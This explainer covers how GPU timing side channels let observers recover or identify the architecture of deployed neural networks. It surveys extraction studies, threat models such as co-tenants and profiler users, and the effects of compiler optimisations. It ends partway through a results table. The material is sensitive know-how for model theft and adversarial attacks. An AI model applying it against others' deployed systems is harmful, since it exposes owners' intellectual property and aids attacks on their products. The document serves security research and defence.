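# How timing reveals the architecture of optimised neural networks running on GPUs

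## What is being recovered, and who can measure the time

A neural network is a program built from layers. Each layer takes in an array of numbers, performs a fixed kind of calculation on it and passes on the result. Most large networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of calculations at once. The time a GPU needs depends on which layers a network has and how large they are, so someone who can measure that time may learn something about the network's design without seeing the model. Security researchers call an unintended source of information about a computation a side channel, or a timing side channel if the information comes from how long the computation takes.

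Engineers often run a network through optimising software before they deploy it, which changes both the tasks the GPU performs and how long each one takes. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the design an observer can still recover, and the answer depends on what they want to recover and what they can measure.

### Architecture and weights

A network's architecture is the types, sizes, order and connections of its layers. ResNet34, a widely used image classifier, begins with a convolution, which slides small filters over the image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. Batch normalisation then rescales the results, and an activation called ReLU sets negative values to zero. After a pooling layer that shrinks the array, convolution, normalisation and activation repeat through most of the network. Every few layers, an addition merges in the output of an earlier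 layer.

Layers also have dimensions. A convolution that takes a colour image with 3 channels and applies 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels has 3 × 3 × 3 × 64 = 1,728 weights. The architecture determines how many weights there are, and training sets their values. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, make the same distinction and add a third group, the hyper-parameters, such as the learning rate, which control training. Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *InferNet*, write a model as *f*<sup>θ</sup>, where *f* is the architecture and θ the learned parameters. Two companies can train the same *f* on different data and get different θ. The GPU performs much the same operations for both models, so running time can reveal information about *f* but ordinarily reveals little about θ.

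Owners have a commercial reason to keep *f* private, because a good design takes a company time and resources to develop. Li, He and colleagues (2021), in *NeurObfuscator*, treat it as valuable intellectual property. Owners also have a security reason. An attacker can fool an image classifier by altering a picture too slightly for people to notice, and usually finds the right alteration by training a substitute model and experimenting on it. The altered picture is more likely to fool the target when the substitute resembles it. In tests by Hu and colleagues, targeted attacks succeeded 14.6% to 25.5% of the time without knowledge of the architecture, and 75.9% of the time with substitutes built on the extracted architecture.

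The case for secrecy is weaker when a product fine-tunes a public model, because the architecture is already published. The owner's choice of public model is still private. Anwar and colleagues think identifying it is worth an attacker's effort, since the core features of such a model are well established and there is less need to extract its parameters.

### From a layer to a kernel

When a program asks a framework such as PyTorch for one convolution, the request passes through several pieces of software, which AMD's *PyTorch traces in TraceLens* describes. The Python call becomes a call to ATen, PyTorch's library for array operations. ATen passes the work to a library from the GPU's maker (MIOpen for AMD, cuDNN for NVIDIA), which runs one or more kernels. A kernel here is a function that runs on the GPU, not a convolution filter, which machine-learning papers also call a kernel.

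Inference, which means running a trained network on new input, is a long series of kernels. The CPU starts each kernel by sending the GPU a request called a kernel launch. Launches join a stream, a queue that keeps them in order. The GPU then spreads the kernel's threads, in blocks, over its streaming multiprocessors, the processors that do the arithmetic. After the last kernel, the CPU copies the result back to main memory.

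Launching a kernel also takes time. According to NVIDIA, crossing between Python and C++ takes 10 to 100 microseconds, and selecting the operation and preparing memory takes another 5 to 20, for each launch. If the kernels are short, the GPU finishes one before the next arrives and sits idle. A trace, a series of measurements taken in order while the network runs, can therefore include both the time the kernels ran and the time the GPU waited between them.

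One layer can run as several kernels. When Hu and colleagues studied cuDNN, it had seven ways to perform a convolution and chose among them at run time. A single convolution layer could run as more than ten kernels, and a typical network ran between 65 and 1,500. So an observer with a perfect list of kernel times would still have to work out where each layer begins and ends. When the team labelled kernels one at a time, from their durations and memory traffic, about 30% of the labels were wrong.

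### How programs share a GPU

One program rarely keeps a large GPU busy, so operators put several on the same chip. NVIDIA's GPUs offer three ways to do this, which differ in what the programs share.

By default, programs sharing a GPU take turns. Each runs in its own context, roughly the equivalent of a process on a CPU, and NVIDIA's *Architecture* explains that the compute engine cannot run work from different contexts at the same time. A scheduler gives each program a time slice. Kim, Lim and colleagues write in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* that a program has the GPU's resources to itself during its slice, and then the hardware moves to the next program in rotation.

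The Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets programs run side by side instead. An operator can cap the share of the multiprocessors that each program uses, but the programs still share caches, memory bandwidth and scheduling hardware. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) describes MPS as lacking the address-space isolation of true virtualisation and unsuitable for customers who distrust one another, but NVIDIA gives each MPS client its own GPU address space. This disagreement matters less for timing, because separate address spaces stop one program from reading another's data, but programs that compete for the same cache can still slow each other down.

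According to NVIDIA (2025), Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU's hardware into up to seven partitions, each with its own multiprocessors, cache banks, memory controllers and paths to memory, so that one client cannot affect another's work or scheduling. Gu, Levine and colleagues nonetheless found a timing signal that crosses the partitions, which they report in *Behind Bars*. A customer's exposure therefore depends partly on whether the operator chose MIG or time-slicing. Microsoft recommends MIG for production work on its cloud and time-slicing for experimentation.

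### Four observers

Many studies of architecture theft measure more than time. Li and colleagues sort attackers into three grades. The weakest knows only how long each operation takes. A stronger one also knows how much data each operation reads from and writes to memory, and the strongest has the cache's performance counters as well. Only the weakest grade tests what time alone reveals. Li and colleagues also put electromagnetic emissions in the weakest grade, reasoning that emissions reflect the cycles each operation takes. Readers interested in remote attacks may prefer to treat emissions separately, since picking them up requires an antenna close to the chip.

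A remote client has the least access. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes commercial services as accepting inputs and returning outputs without revealing the architecture. The client can still time the reply. If the service returns its answer in one piece, the client gets one duration per request, which is the sum of the network travel time, any wait in a queue and the running time of all the model's kernels.

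A co-tenant rents part of the same GPU or machine. They cannot see the other customer's kernels, so they run a small task and note when it takes longer than expected. Under time-slicing, the extra delay includes the other customer's turn on the GPU, and Kim and colleagues used this delay to estimate how long those turns lasted. They measured only times, and the networks they identified were being trained, not used for inference.

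A user with a profiler can list the kernels that ran, with their names, counts and durations. Anwar and colleagues assume an ordinary user without administrator rights who can run NVIDIA's nvprof while the target network performs inference. NVIDIA later added a setting that restricts profiling to administrators. The team reports that cloud platforms do not apply it uniformly, but does not claim that every service is exposed. A profiler provides much more than timing, since kernel names alone can reveal whether the network is doing convolutions or large matrix multiplications, and sometimes the size of the operation.

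Hu and colleagues consider an attacker with physical access to one copy of a product, such as a car's vision system, who attaches equipment to monitor the connection between CPU and GPU and the GPU's memory bus during inference. Signals on the CPU connection show when each kernel starts and ends, and so how long it runs. The memory bus reveals addresses and data volumes, even if the contents are encrypted. In the experiment, the team obtained these quantities from nvprof on an NVIDIA K40 instead of tapping a bus. To allow for a messier signal, they added random noise to the memory volumes. The error in the recovered layer sequences was 0.08 at 5% noise and 0.16 at 30%. This is reassuring for the method, but a real probe may also miss events, which this kind of noise does not simulate.

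### What counts as recovery

Papers use "extraction" and "recovery" for results of very different depth. For ResNet34 the possible answers run as follows.

| What the observer learns | Answer for ResNet34 |
|---|---|
| Workload category | An image network, not a language model |
| Model family | ResNet |
| Exact model, from a candidate list | ResNet34 |
| Layer sequence | Convolution, normalisation, ReLU, pooling, convolution, and so on |
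| Layer dimensions | First convolution: 3 input channels, 64 filters of 7 by 7 |

A layer sequence gives only the order of the layers, while a complete architecture also includes the connections between them, such as which earlier output an addition merges in. Hu and colleagues found these connections by checking which layers read from memory addresses that other layers had written to, and they worked out dimensions from the volume of data read and written. Neither step relied mainly on kernel times, so their reconstruction of whole networks is not evidence that timing alone would be enough.

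Naming a network's category, family or exact model is a classification problem. The observer collects traces from networks they already have, trains a classifier on them and uses it to find which known network a new trace most resembles. Anwar and colleagues used 90 candidate models, compared with 5 to 20 in the earlier studies they compare themselves with, and their best classifier reached 100%. They describe this as recovering the architecture. More precisely, the classifier recovered the model's name, which anyone can use to look up the architecture.

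Recovering a network's layers takes far more information than picking the network from a known list. Picking one item from 90 takes log₂ 90, or about 6.5 bits. A sequence of 100 layers, each of one of the seven types that Hu and colleagues considered, could take up to 100 × log₂ 7, or about 281 bits. The real figure is lower because designers follow conventions (two convolutions in a row with nothing between them are unusual), but it is still far above 6.5. In a test on 60 PyTorch models, Anwar and colleagues needed only three numbers per network to identify it with close to 100% accuracy: the total and average time of one matrix-multiplication kernel, and the total time of one other kernel. Those three numbers are not enough to reconstruct the network's layers.

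The classifier can only answer with a name on its list, even when it is given an unfamiliar design. The team tested a similar case by changing the last layer of 56 vision models so that they sorted images into 10 classes instead of 1,000. The best classifier again scored 100%, with the original model's name counted as the correct answer. That is enough for an attacker who wants to know what a product was built on, but the classifier got a perfect score without reporting that the architecture had changed.

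The 100% result also depends on matching the target's hardware and software. When Anwar and colleagues trained on traces from one NVIDIA GPU and tested on another, the classifier that had been perfect fell to between 42.5% and 45.3%, and the best alternative reached 71.4% to 74.6%. Switching the framework from PyTorch to TensorFlow lowered the first classifier to 51.6%, although it still identified the family correctly 91.0% of the time. Adding TensorFlow traces to the training data restored 100%. An observer who can copy the target's hardware and software therefore has a large advantage over one who has to guess them.

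### Measures of success

Suppose an observer records ten runs, eight of network A and two of network B. They identify every A run correctly but mistake one of the B runs for A. Their accuracy, the share of right answers, is 90%, even though they got half of the B runs wrong.

F1 guards against this. For each network it combines precision (of the runs given this name, how many deserved it) with recall (of the runs that deserved the name, how many got it):

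F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For B, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so F1 is 0.67. For A, precision is 8/9 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.94. The average of the two is 0.80, well below the 90% accuracy. Kim and colleagues report an average F1 of 94.40% for their 20 networks in training.

Suppose B has ten layers and the observer predicts the whole sequence, but leaves out one normalisation and mistakes a pooling layer for an addition. Sequence error is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the predicted list into the true one, divided by the true length, so here it is 2/10, or 0.2. Researchers average this error over their test networks. Hu and colleagues report 0.040 for ResNet34, about four corrections per hundred layers. The error can exceed 1 because a prediction can contain far more layers than the network does. Li and colleagues disguised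 a ResNet-18 so well that the predicted sequence was 44 edits from the truth, an error of 2.44.

Unlike sequence error, fidelity rises as the match improves. Trawicki, Hackett and colleagues (2023) use the term in *Compilation as a Defense* for the similarity between predicted and actual architecture, from 0 for none to 1 for identical. They give no formula, so their values cannot be converted into sequence errors, and the predictions they scored came from cache reads and writes during inference rather than from timing. Zhao and colleagues use fidelity to mean how closely a substitute model matches its target. In that sense, a copy could have high fidelity but quite different layers.

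For numerical answers, such as the number of filters, researchers can use mean absolute error, the average size of the miss. If B's three convolutions have 64, 128 and 256 filters and the observer estimates 64, 120 and 272, the misses are 0, 8 and 16, and the mean absolute error is 8 filters. An error of 8 is much more serious for a layer with 16 filters than for one with 256, which is why Li and colleagues normalise their errors in layer dimensions.

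## Why running time depends on architecture, and what optimisation changes

A GPU spends its time on arithmetic and on moving data to and from memory, and a layer's type and size determine how much of each the layer needs. A simple formula for the shortest time a kernel could take explains why running time carries information about architecture and why two different layers can take the same time.

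### The running-time bound

For a kernel that takes time *T*:

*T* ≥ max(*F* / *P*, *B* / *W*) + *L*

*F* is the number of arithmetic operations in the kernel, counting a multiplication and an addition as two. *P* is the GPU's peak rate in operations per second. *B* is the number of bytes the kernel reads from and writes to the GPU's main memory, and *W* is that memory's bandwidth in bytes per second. *L* is the time added by launching the kernel. The formula takes the larger of *F* / *P* and *B* / *W*, rather than their sum, because a GPU can move data for some threads while others do arithmetic.

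Engineers call the comparison of *F* / *P* with *B* / *W* the roofline model, which Berkeley Lab, a US government research centre, teaches in the same form. The model covers only a kernel that is already running, so launch time must be added. According to NVIDIA's *Optimizing TensorRT Performance*, its guide to software for speeding up trained networks, each launch takes roughly 5 to 15 microseconds (µs) of CPU time. The CPU can send launches ahead while the GPU is busy, so *L* includes only the time the GPU spends waiting. *L* is close to zero for long kernels but can exceed the running time of short ones.

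Whether arithmetic or memory sets the time depends on *F* / *B*, the number of operations per byte, or arithmetic intensity. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives thresholds for the V100, an older data-centre GPU. A kernel on the V100 needs 40 operations per byte to keep the arithmetic units busy if its data comes from the on-chip cache, and 139 if the data comes from main memory. ReLU performs 0.25 operations per byte and a typical pooling layer 2.25, so memory sets the time for both. Convolutions and large matrix multiplications can perform enough operations per byte for arithmetic to set the time. A layer's type therefore largely determines which half of the formula applies, and the resulting time depends on the layer's dimensions.

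### Two convolutions with the same bound

Suppose a GPU performs 100 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and moves 1 TB of data per second. These are round figures. For the A100, NVIDIA gives 312 trillion operations and about 2 TB per second, and MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast* puts the newer B200 at roughly 2,000 trillion operations per second. The network processes one image at a time (a batch size of 1).

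One of its layers is a convolution on an array of 56 by 56 positions with 64 channels. It applies 64 filters of 3 by 3 and produces an output of the same shape. Each output value takes 3 × 3 × 64 multiplications and about as many additions, so the layer needs

2 × (56 × 56 × 64) × (3 × 3 × 64) ≈ 231 million operations.

A later layer is a convolution on 28 by 28 positions with 128 channels, which also keeps its shape:

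2 × (28 × 28 × 128) × (3 × 3 × 128) ≈ 231 million operations.

The totals match because halving the height and width leaves a quarter of the positions, while doubling the channels quadruples the work at each position. Designers often shrink and widen their networks in this way. ResNet34 uses both shapes and then repeats the step twice more.

| Shape of the array | Operations | Arithmetic time | Data moved | Memory time | Bound, without launch |
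|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 × 56 × 64 | 231 million | 2.31 µs | 0.877 MB | 0.88 µs | 2.31 µs |
| 28 × 28 × 128 | 231 million | 2.31 µs | 0.696 MB | 0.70 µs | 2.31 µs |
| 14 × 14 × 256 | 231 million | 2.31 µs | 1.380 MB | 1.38 µs | 2.31 µs |
| 7 × 7 × 512 | 231 million | 2.31 µs | 4.819 MB | 4.82 µs | 4.82 µs |

The data consists of the input, the output and the weights, at two bytes per number. For the 56 × 56 convolution, the input and output take 0.401 MB each and the weights take 0.074 MB. For the 28 × 28 convolution, the input and output take 0.201 MB each and the weights take 0.295 MB.

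If a GPU ran exactly at the bound, an observer could not tell the first three shapes apart by time, even with a perfect clock. Counting the bytes moved would distinguish them, since they move 0.877, 0.696 and 1.380 MB. The observer could identify the 7 × 7 convolution by its time, because loading its 4.72 MB of weights takes longer than doing its arithmetic.

If a ReLU follows the 56 × 56 convolution as its own kernel, it reads the array and writes it back, which moves 0.80 MB and takes 0.80 µs. The arithmetic alone, one comparison per number, would take 0.002 µs. The ReLU also needs its own launch. If a compiler fuses it with the convolution, the GPU sets each negative result to zero before first writing it to memory. The ReLU then moves no data of its own and adds about 0.002 µs, and a trace of kernel times has no separate event for it.

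Launches matter even more than this at such small sizes. At 5 µs per launch, the CPU needs 10 µs to launch the convolution and the ReLU, while the GPU needs only 3.11 µs to run them. Someone who can measure only the total time would therefore learn mostly how many kernels the network has.

### Where real kernels depart from the bound

The bound assumes that every processor on the GPU is busy, but a small kernel may have too few threads for that. NVIDIA gives the extreme example of a single thread that performs 16,000 operations on 16 bytes. Its arithmetic intensity is 1,000 operations per byte, so the GPU's arithmetic rate should set the running time. But nearly all of the GPU is idle, so the time depends instead on how long that one thread takes to finish its steps.

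GPUs also divide work into blocks of threads. In another of NVIDIA's examples, a GPU has eight multiprocessors, each running one block at a time. Twelve blocks take two rounds, with half of the GPU idle in the second, and any number from nine to sixteen also takes two. Running time therefore rises in steps, and layers of different sizes can take the same time. On large GPUs, this mainly affects kernels with fewer than about 300 blocks.

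Padding also makes running time increase in steps. Tensor Cores, the units in NVIDIA's GPUs that multiply small blocks of a matrix, work best on 16-bit data when the number of channels is a multiple of 8. TensorRT rounds other sizes up when it uses these units. A convolution with 57 channels then does the same work as one with 64, so an observer cannot distinguish them by their running time.

A kernel can be slower than the formula predicts because kernels often read the same input more than once and have to calculate memory addresses as well as results. AMD's *Understanding GPU performance* notes that real programs typically reach a significant portion of the limit, so two kernels with the same bound can still differ in running time. The 56 × 56 and 28 × 28 convolutions may well differ because they divide into blocks differently.

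Caches have the opposite effect. NVIDIA's *Performance Analysis of GPU Accelerated Applications Using the Roofline Model* states that the model assumes a kernel's data starts in main memory. But the previous layer has just written the 56 × 56 convolution's 0.4 MB input, so it could still be in the A100's 40 MB cache, which is faster to read from.

Matching times are more common for whole networks, because many different sets of layers add up to the same total. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, recorded the electromagnetic emissions of a small NVIDIA computer during inference and compared the running times of 15 image networks. MobileNetV3-small took about as long as MobileNetV2, and NASNetMobile took about as long as EfficientNetB4, which has nearly four times as many weights. The team could still tell NASNetMobile from EfficientNetB4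 because NASNetMobile's emissions repeatedly dropped to almost nothing, but a client who timed only the whole run would not have seen those drops.

### Fusion

The optimising software is often a deep-learning compiler, which turns a trained network into faster code for a particular chip. Examples include TensorRT, the open-source Apache TVM and PyTorch's torch.compile. All three use operator fusion, which merges several operations into one kernel.

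Vertical fusion merges an operation with the ones that follow it, as with the ReLU above. According to Apache TVM's *Operator Fusion*, a convolution or matrix multiplication can merge with simple operations that follow it, such as adding a constant to each channel and applying a ReLU. TVM's automatic rules do not merge two convolutions. A reduction, such as a sum over many values, can merge with simple operations before it but not with anything after it. The compiler also leaves calls to outside libraries unfused.

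Under these rules, the small kernels disappear from a trace, along with their launches and memory access time. The convolutions and matrix multiplications, whose times depend most on the network's dimensions, stay separate and in their original order. An observer of kernel times can still count these layers, but has trouble telling what kind of activation followed each one.

NVIDIA's *Layer Fusion Catalog* also lists convolution merged with pooling, with scaling and with the addition of another array. Merging with scaling covers batch normalisation, which during inference only multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another. TensorRT can build these numbers into the convolution's weights beforehand, so the GPU spends no time on normalisation that an observer could measure.

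A typical block of ResNet34 has seven layers: convolution, normalisation, ReLU, convolution, normalisation, addition and ReLU. If every pattern matches, TensorRT can run these layers as two kernels. The addition still has to read the output of an earlier layer. In a block of 56 × 56 convolutions, this extra read raises the data moved by the second kernel from 0.877 to 1.278 MB and its memory time to 1.28 µs. Arithmetic still takes longer, at 2.31 µs, so the bound does not change. Timing the kernel might therefore not reveal the extra connection, although counting the bytes it moves could.

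TensorRT can sometimes merge two convolutions as well. A depthwise convolution filters each channel separately, and networks designed for phones, such as MobileNet, follow it with a convolution that mixes the channels. If both use 8-bit integers and the GPU supports merging them, TensorRT may run the pair as one kernel. An observer who assumed one convolution per kernel would undercount the network's convolutions.

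Horizontal fusion merges operations that sit side by side in the network, such as the two matrix multiplications (the gate and up projections) that blocks in many language models apply to the same input. NVIDIA's highlights for TensorRT 11.1 include a fusion that turns these two into one kernel when the model uses a 4-bit number format on the company's DGX Spark desktop computer. The merged kernel still does the arithmetic of both, so it should take about as long as one multiplication twice as wide. Its running time therefore reveals the total work but not the division into two multiplications. Because TensorRT added this fusion for only one type of chip, the same model can produce a different number of kernels on another GPU.

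### Choice of algorithm and autotuning

The count of 231 million operations assumes that the GPU calculates the convolution directly from its definition. Hu and colleagues mention two of the alternatives in NVIDIA's cuDNN library, the Winograd and Fourier methods. For a 3 by 3 filter, a common version of Winograd's method computes a 2 by 2 patch of output with 16 multiplications per channel instead of 36, but needs some extra additions. *F* in the formula has to be the number of operations in the method the GPU actually uses, so the convolution can run in less than 2.31 µs on the example GPU if that method needs fewer operations.

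Both methods convert the data into another form, multiply, and convert the result back, which helps explain why one convolution can run as many kernels. Hu and colleagues found that some of these kernels looked much like normalisation or ReLU, so the choice of algorithm can lead an observer to infer layers that do not exist. But a series of kernels typical of Winograd's method would also point to a filter of about 3 by 3, because a library picks its method partly by the size of the layer, and Winograd's suits small filters.

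Autotuning replaces the library's rule with measurements. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* explains that TensorRT selects the fastest available kernel for each layer on the target GPU while compiling the network into what NVIDIA calls an engine. PyTorch's *torch.compile* offers a max-autotune mode, and a related setting times different versions of a matrix multiplication and picks the best. AutoTVM, a tuner for the TVM compiler, searches among kernel versions that the compiler generates. Trawicki and colleagues describe how it runs batches of candidates on the target hardware and uses the results to choose what to try next.

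Many products use the same cuDNN kernels, so traces from one can help an observer analyse another, but a tuned kernel that AutoTVM generated for one layer on one chip may exist nowhere else. Repeating the optimisation may not produce the same kernels either. NVIDIA warns that two builds of the same network can use different kernels when several are almost equally fast. One cause is that the GPU's clock takes a moment to speed up from idle, which disturbs the comparison of their speeds.

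This variation should affect timing measurements less than profiler data, though. TensorRT swaps one kernel for another only when their measured times are close, so the running time should barely change, while the kernel's name and memory traffic could change much more.

Tuning also leaves a network's repeated blocks, and the points where its dimensions change, visible in the timing. TensorRT saves its measurements and reuses them for any layer with the same configuration, so identical layers in ResNet34 should get the same kernel and take about equally long. TensorRT fixes its choice of kernels when it builds the engine, so an observer can average many runs to reduce noise.

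### Lower precision

Numbers with fewer bits take less time to move, and the GPU can usually calculate with them faster. The A100's peak is 156 trillion operations per second in TF32, a reduced-precision format for 32-bit data, and twice that in 16-bit. If the example GPU also doubled its speed from 16-bit to 8-bit, the 56 × 56 convolution would need 1.16 µs for arithmetic and 0.44 µs for memory. If every layer sped up by the same factor, the trace would shrink but keep its proportions, and an observer could rescale it.

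In real networks, some layers speed up more than others. NVIDIA's *TensorRT 10.14.1 Release Notes* report that TensorRT has no optimised kernels in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, for depthwise convolutions or for grouped convolutions, which divide the channels into sets. FP8 also does not support filters as large as 7 by 7, so TensorRT runs those with slower 16-bit or 32-bit kernels. Converting ResNet34 to FP8 would therefore increase the share of total time taken by its first convolution, which uses 7 by 7 filters, and make that layer easier to recognise.

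TensorRT can also run different layers at different precisions, depending on how the engineer configures it. Converting between formats may add kernels that were not in the original network. These kernels reveal decisions the compiler made, and perhaps the location of a layer that was hard to optimise.

Lower precision makes some dimensions harder to infer from timing. NVIDIA recommends channel counts in multiples of 32 for 8-bit integers, compared with multiples of 8 for 16-bit values. When TensorRT pads an 8-bit layer to fit, any count from 33 to 64 can require the same amount of work. In 16-bit, only counts from 57 to 64 would require the same work as 64 channels.

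### Pruning

Pruning sets unimportant weights to zero or removes them. Its effect on time depends on where the zeros are.

Structured pruning removes weights in a regular pattern. Since the A100, NVIDIA's GPUs have supported a pattern in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The GPU stores the remaining weights with a record of their positions and skips the zeros, which NVIDIA says could in theory double the speed of the multiplication. The arithmetic for the 56 × 56 convolution would then take 1.16 µs instead of 2.31 µs. In practice, the gain for a whole network can be far smaller. In a reply on its developer forum, NVIDIA put it at 1% to 8% for ResNeXt101, a large image classifier, running in 8-bit integers on an A100.

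TensorRT does not use sparse kernels everywhere. NVIDIA's *Data Formats and Tensors* describes a build log that lists separately the layers whose weights fit the sparsity pattern and the layers for which TensorRT selected a sparse kernel. The speed-up can therefore vary between layers, changing their relative durations in the trace. Sparse kernels also create an exception to the rule that timing reveals little about the weights. If a convolution ran faster than the dense method allows, that would suggest its owner had pruned it, although timing would not reveal the values of the remaining weights.

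Another kind of structured pruning removes whole filters, which leaves the layer with fewer output channels and the next layer with fewer input channels. This changes the architecture itself, and so changes the bound. Removing half of the filters from the 56 × 56 convolution halves its arithmetic time. Smaller cuts may not shorten the running time, because of padding and because thread blocks run in rounds.

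Unstructured pruning sets unimportant weights to zero wherever they occur. According to a 2020 NVIDIA presentation, this brings little speedup because irregular data fits poorly with the GPU's matrix instructions and memory, and because recording the positions of the remaining weights can take twice as much space as the weights themselves. An owner may therefore keep the ordinary kernels, which multiply by zero like any other number. An observer then measures almost the same running time as for the unpruned network.

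### Parallel streams

The kernels described so far run one after another. When a network splits into branches that do not depend on each other, TensorRT can place the branches' layers in separate streams, or queues, so that they run at the same time. It calls the extra ones auxiliary streams. These wait for the main stream at the start of an inference, and the main stream waits for them at the end.

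Suppose two branches of a network each contain a kernel that uses only half of the GPU and takes 6 µs. The kernels take 12 µs if they run one after the other in a single stream, but might take about 6 µs if they run concurrently. The total time then depends on the longest path through the network rather than the sum of its kernel times. An observer who measures only the total cannot detect the work done in the shorter branch, and one who sees only whether the GPU is busy cannot see the boundary between the two kernels. If each kernel can fill the GPU alone, running them together hardly changes the total.

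Kernels that run together also compete for the same hardware, so a kernel's running time can depend on what runs beside it. But an observer with detailed kernel times can infer that layers whose kernels overlap do not depend on each other. TensorRT cannot run the layers of an unbranched network in parallel within one inference, so parallel execution does little to disguise such a network.

A server can also use streams to handle several requests at once. One client's kernels then compete with those of other clients, so the delays depend on traffic as well as the architecture. NVIDIA adds that the kernels TensorRT picked on an idle GPU may no longer be the best under these conditions.

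### Batching

A server can combine requests into a batch instead of running them separately side by side. Each kernel then processes several inputs, which multiplies the arithmetic but lets the GPU load the weights only once. The effect on running time depends on the layer.

In NVIDIA's example, a fully connected layer has 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs. At batch size 1, it performs about one operation per byte moved to or from memory, and at batch size 512 it performs 315. On the example GPU, the lower bound on running time at batch size 1 is 8.4 µs, almost all of it spent loading weights. At batch size 512, arithmetic sets the bound, which is 42.9 µs, or about five times as long for 512 times the work.

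By contrast, arithmetic already limits the 56 × 56 convolution at batch size 1, so eight inputs take eight times as long, or 18.5 µs. The bound for the 28 × 28 convolution also rises to 18.5 µs. The 7 × 7 convolution now has the same bound, because the eight inputs share its weights and arithmetic replaces memory as the limit. At batch size 1 its bound was twice that of the other two, so batching has removed a difference that the observer could have used.

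A trace recorded at one batch size is therefore a poor guide to timings at another. An observer who does not know the batch size must also work it out. Seeing the same network at several sizes could help, because it shows which layers take longer as the batch grows and which hardly change. Larger batches also reduce the gaps between kernels, because longer kernels give the CPU more time to send the next launch.

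NVIDIA describes a server that holds each request for a fixed period and batches it with any others that arrive. For a client who measures only the reply time, this wait adds a delay unrelated to the network's layers. The running time also depends on how many other clients sent requests at that moment.

When the input size changes, TensorRT has to recalculate array sizes throughout the network, so the next inference can take longer. PyTorch may recompile the code, up to eight times by default, after which it falls back on uncompiled code. A service that accepts many input sizes could therefore expose the timing of both compiled and uncompiled code.

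### CUDA graphs

CUDA graphs reduce launch overhead. According to NVIDIA's *CUDA Graphs*, a program describes a series of operations and their dependencies once, the software prepares as much as possible in advance, and the CPU can then launch the whole series repeatedly with very little work. An ordinary launch typically takes 20 to 200 µs per operation, including the framework's own work, while launching an entire graph takes about 10 µs, according to *CUDA Graph*, NVIDIA's guide for deep-learning engineers.

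The same kernels still run when a CUDA graph is used. *CUDA Graphs* (2021), a training presentation from OLCF, a US supercomputing centre, shows a timeline of five kernels with and without a graph. The order is the same in both cases, but with the graph the gaps between kernels are shorter and the kernels finish earlier.

Launching the kernels as one CUDA graph makes the total time depend more on the sizes of the layers. For example, if a network has 100 kernels that take 2.31 µs each, and every launch takes 5 µs, the run takes about 500 µs. It would take about as long if half of the kernels were much shorter. Launched as one graph, the same network takes about 10 µs for the launch and 231 µs for the kernels, plus any small gaps between them. Because the number of launches no longer sets the total, a CUDA graph could make the architecture more visible to a remote client who sees only the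 total time.

When a single submission replaces separate kernel launches, an observer on the connection between CPU and GPU loses the kernel boundaries that those launches marked. An observer with kernel times from the GPU itself keeps those boundaries and gets a cleaner trace, because CPU delays no longer lengthen the gaps between kernels.

Gaps between kernels may not disappear even inside a graph. In one NVIDIA test, kernels took 2.9 µs each to execute. Ordinary launches that overlapped with execution brought the time per kernel to 3.8 µs, and a graph can reduce the extra 0.9 µs. But NVIDIA notes that even an empty kernel takes time to run. A newer option makes the boundaries between kernels less clear by letting a kernel start before the previous one has completely finished. Graphs can also run independent branches in parallel, which affects timing in the same way as separate streams.

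PyTorch uses CUDA graphs in its "reduce-overhead" mode and turns them on by default with max-autotune, but operations whose output size depends on the data can prevent a network from being recorded as a graph. If an engineer puts only part of a network in a graph, the ordinary launches before and after it may leave pauses that mark where the recorded part begins and ends. According to PyTorch, its version for TensorRT makes a new recording for each new input size, so the first request of each size is slower. A client can learn something about the software from this delay, but very little about the layers.

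### Two predictions

Trawicki and colleagues predict that optimisation hides the architecture. They argue that existing attacks recognise how the kernels in shared libraries such as cuDNN use memory, so kernels that a compiler generates and tunes for one model should make those attacks less accurate. Fusion should also help hide the architecture, because when a ReLU runs inside a convolution, the kernel times show no boundary between them.

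The opposite prediction is that optimisation replaces one pattern with another, which an observer can learn. Compilers follow rules, many of them published, and anyone can download TensorRT or TVM, so an observer can compile the networks they suspect and record how each one runs. Horváth and colleagues did this with their 15 networks, compiled with TensorRT in 16-bit, and could tell them apart using both emissions and time. They trained and tested on the same device, which made the task easier.

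Both predictions could be true of the same network. Fusion might make its layer sequence impossible to recover, while the compiled version's timing still identifies it from a list of candidates. To test the second prediction, researchers have to train the observer on compiled networks. If an observer trained only on uncompiled networks fails, that shows the timing pattern changed, but the observer might still have learned the new pattern from compiled examples.

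## Experiments that read kernel times from a profiler

Researchers have mostly used profilers on networks running directly in PyTorch or TensorFlow, without a deep-learning compiler. Their results are therefore a baseline for how much the pattern of kernel times reveals before a compiler changes it.

### Recovering the layer sequence

In 2019, Hu and colleagues proposed a way to recover a network's architecture without knowing anything about the network beforehand, even its family. Hu, Liang and colleagues reported the finished method a year later in *DeepSniffer*. They ran inference on PyTorch networks using an NVIDIA K40 and recorded each kernel's running time. From memory counters, they also obtained the amount of data each kernel read, the amount it wrote, and the ratio of its input to its output. For an observer who can also see memory addresses, they added the distance from each kernel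 back to the furthest earlier kernel whose output it uses.

These numbers often aren't enough to identify a kernel's layer type, so DeepSniffer borrows from speech recognition, where software uses the rest of a sentence to choose between words that sound the same. It first estimates the probability that each kernel belongs to each of seven layer types. A recurrent neural network, which processes a series in order, then takes the earlier kernels into account. Finally, a search finds the most probable sequence of layers for the whole run, grouping consecutive kernels into one layer where that fits best.

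Suppose a kernel's measurements fit normalisation and ReLU equally well. If the two layers before it were a convolution and then a normalisation, the search picks ReLU, because a second normalisation in a row would be very unusual.

To train the system, the team generated 8,500 random networks from common building blocks, such as a convolution followed by a ReLU. Training minimises −log P(*L*\* | *X*), where P is the probability the system assigns to the true layer sequence *L*\* given the series of kernel measurements *X*. This loss falls to zero as the probability approaches 1. The team then tested the system on published networks.

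| Network | Memory addresses used | Sequence error |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | No | 0.017 |
| AlexNet | No | 0.020 |
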